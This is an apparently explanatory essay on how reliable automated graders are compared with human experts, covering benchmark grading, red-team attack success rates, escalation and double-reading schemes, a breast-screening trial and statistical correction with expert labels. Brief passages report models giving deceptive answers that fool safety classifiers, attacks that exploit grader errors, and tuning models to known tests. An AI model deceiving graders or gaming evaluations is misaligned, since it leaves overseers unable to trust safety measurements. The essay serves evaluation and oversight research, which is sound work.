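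A preference counted as 0 or 1 and a tie as 0.5, and agreement between two verdicts was 1 minus the difference between them. The automated grader's agreement with the experts averaged 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with each other averaged 70.8%. A coin toss would score 50% on this measure, so the experts were 21 points above chance and the grader was 16 points above, about a quarter less. The comparison excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often couldn't handle, for instance because they required internet access or programming languages other than Python.

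Patwardhan and colleagues offered the grader as a cheaper proxy but still recommended human experts. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark with automated grading. In June 2026 it replaced its single grader with a rotating panel of three models, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, and version 2.1 also uses a panel. A panel makes the results depend less on one model's quirks, but using one isn't evidence that the results agree better with experts.

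Automated graders have come closer to human levels of agreement on narrower tasks. The grader that Singh and colleagues tested came close to their experts' near-perfect agreement, by the same measure that GDPval uses. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) reports a check on questions about long chat histories. On a random sample, the automated grader agreed with one person on 92.9% of items and with another on 90.6%, while the two people agreed with each other on 92.7%. On the full set of checked requests, all three figures were between 86% and 88%.

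An automated grader can match the level of agreement between people much more easily where people often disagree. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.949 between human graders. Every automated grader fell short, and the weakest, GLM, reached 0.793 in one variant of the test and 0.844 in the other. On an essay question where two people's marks have a correlation of only 0.4, a grader with the same flaws as GLM might look as good as a human examiner.

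*SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), a study of German tax law, shows the opposite pattern, in which experts agree poorly but the grader seems to follow their average. The study divided examination solutions into single legal statements, each worth a set number of points. Three people with a background in tax law independently graded how well the models' answers covered 20 of these statements. Their intraclass correlation was only 0.367, and all three gave the same score in just three cases.

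The researchers then compared the automated grader with averaged human scores on 59 statements. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.718. Ignoring ties, the grader and the human average therefore ordered about 86% of pairs the same way. Agreement can be this high because averaging removes some of the individual graders' noise.

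The agreement is higher than the first result would suggest. If the intraclass correlation is 0.367, even a perfect grader should have a correlation of only about 0.8 with the average of three people. For scores that follow a bell curve, a tau of 0.718 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9. The 59 statements were probably less contentious than the 20, or the estimate from so few statements was too low. Kendall's tau also does not measure how strict a grader is, so a grader that gave every answer half the points it deserved would still have a perfect tau.

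### Could the grader replace a reviewer?

Nagl and colleagues checked their grader's strictness by having three reviewers mark each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. Across all 45, the average score from the grader, GPT-5.4-mini, was only 0.01 points out of 100 below the reviewers'. On a single solution, however, its score was typically 10.8 points away from the reviewers' average. The overall averages nearly matched because the grader scored some solutions too high and others too low, and these errors cancelled out.

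An error of 10.8 points may still be acceptable, because the three reviewers' highest and lowest marks differed by 23.9 points on average. The researchers therefore used a formal substitution test devised by Calderon and colleagues to check whether the grader could replace a reviewer.

The test sets one reviewer aside and checks, for each solution that person marked, whether the person or the grader came closer to the remaining reviewers. Because the grader costs less, it gets an allowance, here 15 percentage points, so it can do somewhat worse than the person and still win. The grader beats that reviewer if its results, with the allowance, are too good to be explained by chance. The researchers repeat this for every reviewer and calculate the winning rate, which is the share of reviewers that the grader beat. The grader passes if this rate is at least one half.

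GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, a winning rate of 0.60. The other four graders failed the test. A second version of the test used the mark given by the person who wrote the task as the reference. GPT-5.4-mini again scored 0.60 on human-written solutions, but 0.00 on model-written ones. All six graders did worse on the model-written solutions.

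This result is worrying for AI oversight, where the work to be graded usually comes from a model, but it is tentative. There were only 15 model-written solutions, and each reviewer marked nine of them on average. A grader has to show a statistically significant result against each reviewer, and with so few solutions it could fail for lack of data. The passes are just as uncertain, since the 95% interval around GPT-5.4-mini's 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. The fall in the grader's correlation with the reviewers, from 0.76 on human-written solutions to 0.64 on model-written ones, is better evidence that something changed.

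### What people found when they checked flagged attacks

Red teaming gives a grader even less familiar material, because an attack can make a model produce strange or garbled text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. People rated only the responses that a trained classifier called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Instructions that wouldn't have worked could still count, because the raters judged whether the model was trying to comply.

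The paper's abstract gives 6,642 labelled responses, but its introduction gives 6,442. The first figure is almost certainly right, because it is the sum of the 2,370 responses the researchers labelled and the 4,272 that paid workers labelled. The paper also swaps two percentages, giving the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. People therefore considered only 22% of the flagged responses harmful.

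The researchers then tested four other graders on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful and half harmless. Their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, was right on 45% of one model's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's. Changing the score above which a response counts as harmful wouldn't have helped much. Given one harmful and one harmless response from Llama 3.1 8B, the grader JailJudge would have scored the harmful one higher 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

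These graders may do better than a coin toss across everything a red team produces. StrongREJECT had already removed most of the obvious refusals, leaving the responses most likely to confuse another grader. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals, which a grader judges correctly 99% of the time, and the other 100 are confusing ones, which it judges correctly 55% of the time. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, but the 55% matters more for measuring attacks because most of the reported successes come from the confusing responses.

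The balanced test prevents a grader from scoring 78% by calling everything harmless, but its accuracy figures don't describe the mix of flagged responses that people saw. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed, so we don't know how many harmful ones it missed. Both the graders and the attacked models are also several generations old. Current models may well be better graders, but an organiser should test them on outputs from attacked models before relying on them.

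### Comparing attack success rates

Grading errors can make two equally safe systems look different. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives a simple formula for the rate that a grader will report on average:

reported success rate = true-positive rate × true success rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true success rate)

The true-positive rate is the share of real successes that the grader counts as successes, and the false-positive rate is the share of failures that it counts as successes. In the paper's example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. But if the two rates are 76% and 16% on the first system's outputs, and 90% and 30% on the second's, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison. The paper cites a real case in which graders often mistook one of Claude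 2.1's safe ways of responding for harmful behaviour, an error they rarely made with other models.

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) measured how results change when only the grader changes. The researchers used Garak, an open-source program that runs ready-made attacks on language models, against three models. Garak's own graders, most of which search for fixed words or patterns, and Grok 4.1 each scored the same responses. Grok disagreed with Garak's graders on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories. The reported attack success rates could shift by up to 33% depending on the grader.

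In one category, the two graders disagreed 97% of the time. Two graders guessing at random between success and failure would disagree only about half the time, so these two were probably applying nearly opposite definitions of success. Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2's verdicts as the reference and found that choosing a better grader raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. They also checked GPT-5.2 against human labels, but most of the reference answers still come from a single model. The result is stronger evidence that old pattern-matching graders are unreliable than that two good modern ones would disagree as much.

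Even with a perfect grader, two success rates may measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a study that reported 89% success for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method succeeded on a request if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second had only one response per request. The first could therefore have scored higher even if each of its responses was less likely to be harmful.

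In the paper's own experiment, sending plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness of its responses turned up, succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 special attack methods in an earlier study reached 88%, though that study used a different grader.

The requests can also be flawed. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. A grader that counts a helpful reply to that question as a successful attack is applying its instructions correctly, but an organiser learns nothing about danger from the result.

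### Selecting for the grader's mistakes

Repeated attempts also give a grader more chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and its errors are independent. If an attacker collects 50 harmless responses to one request, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

This result depends on the grader's errors being independent across responses. If the grader instead misjudges every harmless response to 5% of the requests and none to the rest, the chance of getting a misjudgment on any one request stays at 5% however many responses the attacker collects. Real graders probably fall between these two cases.

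*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested an attack called Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at a request and keeps the response that a grader scores as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers accounted for false successes. Another attack uses the grader's verdicts to choose its next attempt, so it can learn to produce responses that the grader wrongly labels harmful. As the attacks went on, the harmfulness that people saw in the responses hardly increased.

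The researchers advise collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged response independently has a 22% chance of being truly harmful, a set of five will include at least one truly harmful response 71% of the time.

The same selection can happen without an attacker. A developer who tries 50 versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the best safety score will tend to choose a version whose dangerous answers the grader misses. This is the winner's curse again, but testing the winner on new questions won't remove it unless a different judge scores them.

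Automated graders can also favour familiar work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5 grader agreed less with experts when it judged strong OpenAI models, and they connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. Strong models are also harder to judge, and the experts agreed less with each other about them. But the gap between the grader's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other was smallest for other companies' models, and difficulty alone doesn't easily explain that.

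Nagl and colleagues found little sign of such favouritism. Graders from different companies ranked the AI systems in much the same order. They also tested whether GPT-5.4-mini rewarded solutions simply for using the same words as the reference solution. It gave such solutions less credit than the human reviewers did.

To limit favouritism, Artificial Analysis uses models from three companies to grade its office-work benchmark. The same model always grades a given criterion, and it decides the verdict alone. This spreads any favouritism across the benchmark, but nothing offsets that model's quirks on an individual criterion.

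A model under test may mislead the grader more directly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research in which models gave deceptive answers that sounded harmful and fooled safety classifiers. This makes a model look easier to attack than it is, but the same ability could hide danger from a grader that looks for reassuring language. Developers may also tune their models to a known test. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in September that private test material would make up 40% of its main index, double the previous share, to make gaming harder. Secret questions don't protect against a weakness in the grader that models can exploit on any question, such as a preference for long answers.

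Checking results instead of descriptions gives a model fewer ways to do this. In another of the firm's benchmarks, models carry out tasks in simulated business software, and a program inspects the software's final state. A persuasive report doesn't raise the score, and a model that breaks a rule during a task scores zero for it. Medical advice has no final state that a program can inspect, so the hospital can't copy this method directly.

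### What a fixed grader does well

Expert grading is often too expensive to be a realistic alternative. In the main GDPval comparison, each model produced three pieces of work for each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each piece. Each model therefore needed 1,980 comparisons, which took more than an hour each on average. An organiser who wants to test every new version of a chatbot can't use 2,000 hours of expert time on each one.

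Automated graders are also cheap enough to check every answer, which is especially valuable when dangerous answers are rare. Suppose five of the hospital's 1,000 answers could kill a patient. A physician who reads a random 100 of them has a 59% chance of seeing none of the five. A grader that reads all 1,000 and catches 80% of the dangerous answers will find four on average. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will raise about 50 false alarms.

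A fixed grader can also make comparisons over time more reliable. If the hospital's physicians judged last year's chatbot and different physicians judge this year's, the results may differ only because the physicians changed. An automated grader can score both sets of answers on the same day under the same instructions. If it is equally strict with both chatbots, its strictness doesn't affect the comparison.

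Its errors are also easier to measure than a physician's, because it can judge thousands of answers with known verdicts at little cost. Once the hospital knows the two error rates, it can turn the earlier formula around:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose the grader recognises 80% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If it flags 95 of the 1,000 answers, the estimated share of dangerous answers is (0.095 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 6%. The calculation doesn't identify which answers are dangerous, and it depends heavily on rates that may change with the chatbot. If a new chatbot's style raises the false-positive rate to 8%, the same 95 flags would give an estimate of only about 2%.

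## Combining the three: escalation, second readings and expert spot checks

The hospital can use an automated grader to assess every answer and have physicians read only the answers where their judgment is most useful. The organiser then has to decide which answers those are, and whether the physicians should see the grader's verdict before giving their own.

### Passing uncertain cases upwards

One option is to let an automated grader decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a better judge. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) turned this into a procedure with a statistical guarantee. The graders picked the better of two answers, and the aim was to match people's choices.

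1. The organiser sets a target, such as 85% agreement with people on the cases the graders decide, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%.
2. People judge a random calibration set of about 500 pairs. Each grader judges the same pairs and reports its confidence in each verdict.
3. The organiser starts with a very high confidence threshold for each grader and lowers it until the evidence no longer supports the target.
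4. The cheapest grader judges each new pair. If its confidence reaches the threshold, its verdict stands. Otherwise a stronger grader tries.
5. If no grader is confident enough, the pair gets no verdict, and the organiser can pass it to a person.

The third step needs a margin for chance. Suppose 300 calibration pairs clear a threshold and the grader disagrees with people on 36 of them, or 12%. If the true rate were 15%, 36 or fewer disagreements would occur only about 8% of the time, so the threshold is acceptable. At a lower threshold, 350 pairs qualify and the grader disagrees on 46, or 13%. With a true rate of 15%, 46 or fewer disagreements would occur nearly a fifth of the time, so the organiser should stop at the higher threshold. When Jung and colleagues used GPT-4 alone without this margin, it met an 85% agreement target in only 54% of their runs.

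With the margin, their three graders met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs on chatbot conversations. They decided 63% of the pairs, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the verdicts. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time. Because this version prompted each grader five times per pair, it cost nearly three times as much as one pass by GPT-4. A version with one prompt per pair cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still decided 61% of the pairs.

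Jung and colleagues used repeated prompts to improve the confidence scores, because the models were overconfident when asked directly. They showed a model several people's past choices, one person at a time, and had it predict each person's verdict. Its confidence was high only if these predictions agreed. On one data set, this cut the typical gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from about 22 percentage points to 10.

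The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases are a random sample from the same population as the new cases. In one test, the graders met the target even though the calibration pairs and the new pairs came from different chatbots, but a larger difference could still break the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that people's choices are correct, and it covers only average agreement. Suppose 60 of the hospital's 1,000 answers are dangerous, and the grader decides 800 of the 1,000 with 95% agreement. It can be wrong on 40, and all 40 could be dangerous answers that it passed. Two-thirds of the dangerous answers would then get through even though the guarantee was met. A hospital should therefore set a separate, much stricter target for "safe" verdicts.

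How much work escalation saves depends on whether a system is less confident when it is wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems audit patient records. For each system, they chose the rule for accepting audits or sending them to a person that required the least human review, then tested it on new cases. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

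Both shares are surprisingly large, given that reviewers who never erred could bring GPT-5.4 to 76% on average by correcting a random 12% of its audits. Part of the difference is presumably a safety margin, because Chatrath and colleagues required statistical evidence that the target was met. An organiser should still compare any escalation rule with random review, since a rule based on poor confidence scores may save little.

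### Confident errors and random checks

Escalation can't catch an error that the grader makes confidently. If the grader has learned an outdated guideline, it will pass advice based on that guideline, and no physician will see it. Adding graders and escalating their split votes helps only if the graders don't all make the same mistake, and Kohli's nine models often made the same mistakes.

The remedy is to have physicians read a random sample of the answers that the grader accepted. Suppose it accepted 10,000 answers and 100 of them are dangerous. A random sample of 300 will include at least one dangerous answer about 95% of the time. Finding none is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1% are dangerous, but only weak evidence about rarer dangers, as with red-teaming that finds no problems.

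Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that leaving out uncertain cases can bias an evaluation if graders abstain more often where a model does worse. A hospital that calculated its danger rate only from confident verdicts might judge a chatbot safer than it is because the chatbot's bad answers confused the graders. Counting the escalated cases and the random checks in their proper proportions avoids this.

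### Two readings, and a third when they differ

Another arrangement gives every case two independent readings. The GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, has used it for essays. A trained person and a scoring program mark each essay separately. If their marks are close, the essay gets the average, and if not, a second person marks it.

For yes-or-no verdicts, calling in a third reader only when the first two disagree gives the same result as a majority vote of three, because the third vote can't change a verdict the first two agree on. If each reader is independently right 80% of the time, the first two agree on 68% of cases, so the organiser needs on average 2.32 readings per case instead of 3, and the final verdict is right 89.6% of the time.

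The weakness is again that readers can make the same error. Two independent readers of this quality will both be wrong on 4% of cases, and those cases never reach the third reader. If their errors correlate at 0.39, the average among Kohli's models, the figure rises to about 10%. A person and a machine may therefore make a better pair than two similar machines, provided the person hasn't seen the machine's verdict.

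The two readers can also try to settle the dispute themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two strong models look for the exact point where they disagreed and change their answers if persuaded. A weaker model then judged the result and was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a debate in which each model had to defend its original answer. But the main analysis assumes at least one model starts with the right answer. If both settle on a wrong one, the judge will normally accept it.

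### What the MASAI trial tested

Breast screening provides much stronger evidence, because researchers can wait to see which cancers the readers missed. In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, with a consensus meeting or arbitration where necessary (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

AI can become another independent reader. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist plus AI found 261, two radiologists plus AI found 269, and AI alone found 246. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists didn't know the AI's results, and an examination with a high enough AI score went to the consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared it. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that replacing one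 radiologist with AI also reduced false positives overall.

The MASAI trial, also in Sweden, used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each examination. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. A computer randomly assigned each woman's images to one of two groups after the scan. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

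The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images first without the program's marks on suspicious areas, then with them. They had instructions to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The second reader in either group could see the first reader's assessment, so the readings weren't independent.

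The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman has passed screening, either before her next screening or within two years of her last scheduled one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The group sizes in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the detection rates from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis.

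| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women passed (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial was designed to show that AI support would raise the rate of interval cancers by at most 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its aim but did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

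The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because AI-supported screening found roughly 75 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have come to light during follow-up. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

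AI oversight can learn most from how the researchers tested the arrangement. They compared the whole system of people and software with existing practice, then counted the missed cases. The hospital could similarly assign conversations at random to two checking procedures and track what happened to the patients.

The size of the saving may not carry over. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the 44% came mostly from dropping second readings. A hospital where one physician reads each chatbot answer has no second reading to drop. It could save time only by leaving some answers to the grader alone, which MASAI didn't test.

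The grading task was also unusually favourable. Transpara's developers had used more than 200,000 examinations, and biopsy results supported the annotations of over 10,000 cancers. Few organisers have comparable data on dangerous chatbot advice. People grading AI may also face deliberate deception, which mammogram readers do not, and a new chatbot can suddenly introduce new kinds of mistakes. Even within breast screening, the trial covered only one AI system and one reading centre.

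### Correcting a grader's average with expert labels

Sometimes the organiser only needs to know how common dangerous answers are. Prediction-powered inference estimates this from many machine grades and a few expert labels. The grader judges everything, experts judge a random sample, and the difference between their verdicts on that sample corrects the grader's average:

corrected rate = grader's rate on the large set + (experts' rate − grader's rate) on the sample

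Suppose the grader flags 10.4% of 10,000 answers. Physicians also judge 500 other answers from the same source and call 48 of them dangerous (9.6%), while the grader flags 52 of those 500 (10.4%). The grader's rate on the 500 is 0.8 points higher than the physicians', so we subtract 0.8 points from its rate on the 10,000 and estimate that 9.6% are dangerous. On average, this method gives the rate the experts would have found by reading everything, however biased the grader is. It doesn't need the grader's error rates from an earlier test, which might no longer hold.

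Its precision does depend on the grader. With N machine grades and n expert labels,

variance = Var(grader's verdict)/N + Var(expert's verdict − grader's verdict)/n

Suppose the true rate is 10% and the grader is wrong on 5% of answers, half of them missed dangers and half false alarms. The grader then also flags 10%, and its verdicts have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The difference between the expert's verdict and the grader's is +1 on 2.5% of answers, −1 on another 2.5% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.05. With 10,000 machine grades and 500 labels, the total is

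0.09/10,000 + 0.05/500 = 0.000109

The 500 labels alone would give a variance of 0.09/500, or 0.00018. To reach 0.000109 without the grader, the hospital would need 0.09/0.000109, or about 825 labels. The grader has saved about 325 expert readings, or 16 hours at three minutes each. More machine grades would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining variance comes from the 500 labels. With unlimited machine grades, the estimate would be as precise as one from 900 labels alone.

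A refined version takes a weighted average of the corrected rate and the rate from the expert labels alone. The best weight for the corrected rate is the covariance of the expert's and grader's verdicts divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the grader's verdicts, which is 0.065/(1.05 × 0.09), or 0.69. With this weight, the estimate from 500 expert labels is as precise as one from about 990 without the grader.

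### Why the grader can't replace the labels

Dorner and colleagues proved that for yes-or-no verdicts no unbiased method using the same random samples can beat this refined version. With unlimited machine grades, it multiplies the value of each expert label by

1/(1 − correlation²)

where the correlation is between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. In the example it is 0.72, so each label is worth at most 2.1.

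They then showed that the multiplier can't exceed 2 if the grader is right at least half the time but no more often than the chatbot it judges. The hospital's example doesn't quite meet this condition, because the grader is right on 95% of answers and the chatbot on 90%. A more general limit covers graders that make fewer mistakes than the chatbot. If the grader makes half as many, as here, the limit is 4, though the actual multiplier is only 2.1.

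A simple example shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are dangerous, and the grader flags all of them along with an equal number of safe ones. The grader and the chatbot are then each wrong on 1% of answers. Half the flags are false, so experts still have to find out how many are real, and the multiplier is just under 2.

The gain can be much smaller. The grader in the earlier example caught 80% of dangerous answers and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones. If only 1% of a new chatbot's answers are dangerous, the grader's multiplier is at most 1.11. As the chatbot improves, a larger share of the flags are false alarms, and a grader that once helped estimate the danger rate adds almost nothing.

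Uncorrected grades can rank systems backwards. Suppose a weak model grades several better ones on yes-or-no questions, and each of them correctly answers every question the grader does. Their scores can then differ only on questions the grader gets wrong. The grader marks correct answers to those questions as errors, so the best model, which gives the most correct answers, comes last. Even if a grader agrees with experts 95% of the time, two models' scores might have to differ by more than 10 points before the organiser could be sure which model is better.

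In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found multipliers above 2 only when leading models judged much weaker ones or, if the grader gave probabilities, slightly weaker ones. The models date from 2024, but the proof doesn't depend on their age. An organiser may still do better if judging is much easier than answering, as when a program can check a result, or if there is enough data to train a specialised grader. Experts can also sample some groups of answers more heavily than others.

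*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building the grader's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate, with separate rates for different kinds of output. If the organiser has reliable outside information about these rates, the estimate could improve beyond Dorner and colleagues' limit, but information from an older chatbot could bring back the bias that the expert labels were supposed to remove.

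### When adding a person doesn't help

All these arrangements rely on a person improving on the machine's verdict. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while teams gained at creating content. Teams usually beat both the people and the AI alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

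This comparison is demanding because an organiser may not know beforehand which is better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 also showed no clear overall effect. Still, the pattern suggests giving people the cases where they do better than the machine, instead of asking them to approve everything.

One reason for the losses is that people follow the machine when it is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers gave the correct rating 45.5% of the time, down from 82.3%. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. In another study, ten readers' median sensitivity on cancers the AI had missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

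These results don't contradict MASAI. Both experiments included far more AI errors than readers would meet in practice, so they show what happens when the AI is wrong but not how often it is wrong. An overseer needs to know both, because a rare error that every reader repeats tends to go undetected.

People can also ignore good advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult diagnostic cases. Physicians who could consult it had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't.

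Recchia and colleagues tested whether simple aids help people who know that an AI system is usually right. In the first of two studies, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was known to answer 75% of them correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but not overall. In the second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

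They also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment, whose participants may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it stops working once people have no knowledge that the model lacks. An organiser should therefore check whether a human reviewer does better than always accepting the machine's verdict.

The reviewer's instructions matter too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for points the AI had wrongly awarded, using what they knew of its weaknesses, or to concentrate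 on borderline cases. The workshops didn't measure which approach caught more errors, but asking one person to regrade everything wastes the grader's main advantage.

### A budget for a grading task

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 chatbot answers and 50 hours of physicians' time, enough for 1,000 readings. It wants to find dangerous answers and estimate how common they are. As before, 10% are dangerous, and the grader is wrong on 5%, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms. It flags 1,000 answers, of which 750 are dangerous, and passes another 250 dangerous ones. The table assumes for now that the physicians are always right.

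| Answers the physicians read | Dangerous answers found | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random, without using the grader | 100 | 0.95 points |
| 1,000 random, corrected with the grader | 100 | 0.69 points |
| All 1,000 flagged | 750 | no estimate |
| 500 random and 500 other flagged | 425 | 0.75 points |

Reading only flagged answers would find the most dangers, but the hospital would never learn about the 250 that the grader missed. The split in the last row is better for a first round. The random half should contain 12 or 13 of the missed answers, enough to show roughly how many there are and perhaps what they have in common. If most rely on the same outdated guideline, the hospital can add a criterion to the rubric and regrade all 10,000 answers.

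To estimate the rate from the split sample, the hospital calculates the dangerous share separately for flagged and passed answers, then weights the results by 10% and 90%. Pooling all 1,000 readings would greatly overstate the danger because flagged answers make up far more than 10% of the sample.

The correction treats the physicians' verdicts as the truth, but physicians will also make mistakes. The hospital could use 100 of the readings for second opinions, but it would then read 100 fewer flagged answers and find about 75 fewer dangers. In the random sample, the physician and the grader will probably disagree on about 25 answers, which could go to the physician with the best test results. The other 75 second readings should cover answers they agreed on, because checking only the disagreements would miss the errors they share. Nobody should see an earlier verdict before giving their own.

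### A budget for a search task

Now suppose the hospital has 100 hours to find ways of making the chatbot give dangerous advice. Unknown to the hospital, the chatbot has 30 medical flaws and 20 technical ones, such as obeying instructions hidden in an uploaded document. The hospital's best medical tester finds 80% of the medical flaws in 40 hours but never tries technical attacks. In the same time, a programmer finds 60% of the technical flaws but none of the medical ones. An automated attacker, with a grader that flags its apparent successes, finds 40% of each kind, but people need 20 hours to check the 400 flagged attempts.

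| Use of the 100 hours | Flaws found, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Medical tester for 100 hours | 29 |
| Medical tester for 40 hours, programmer for 40, 20 hours idle | 36 |
| The same two people, plus 20 hours checking the automated attacker's results | 42 |

The medical tester finds 24 flaws in the first 40 hours and only about 5 in the next 60, because few medical flaws remain. The programmer adds 12 in 40 hours. The automated attacker finds 20 flaws, but the people also find about 14 of them, so it adds about 6. These figures assume that each search is independent within its type of flaw. If the automated attacker finds only the easy flaws, checking its results may add almost nothing, and the 20 hours would be better spent on a third person with a different speciality.

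The three should first test separately, because the overlap in their findings gives a rough idea of how many flaws of each kind remain. They should then share their results so that each tester can search where the others haven't found flaws. Graders should not see one another's results, because a grader who knows a colleague's verdict may simply repeat it.
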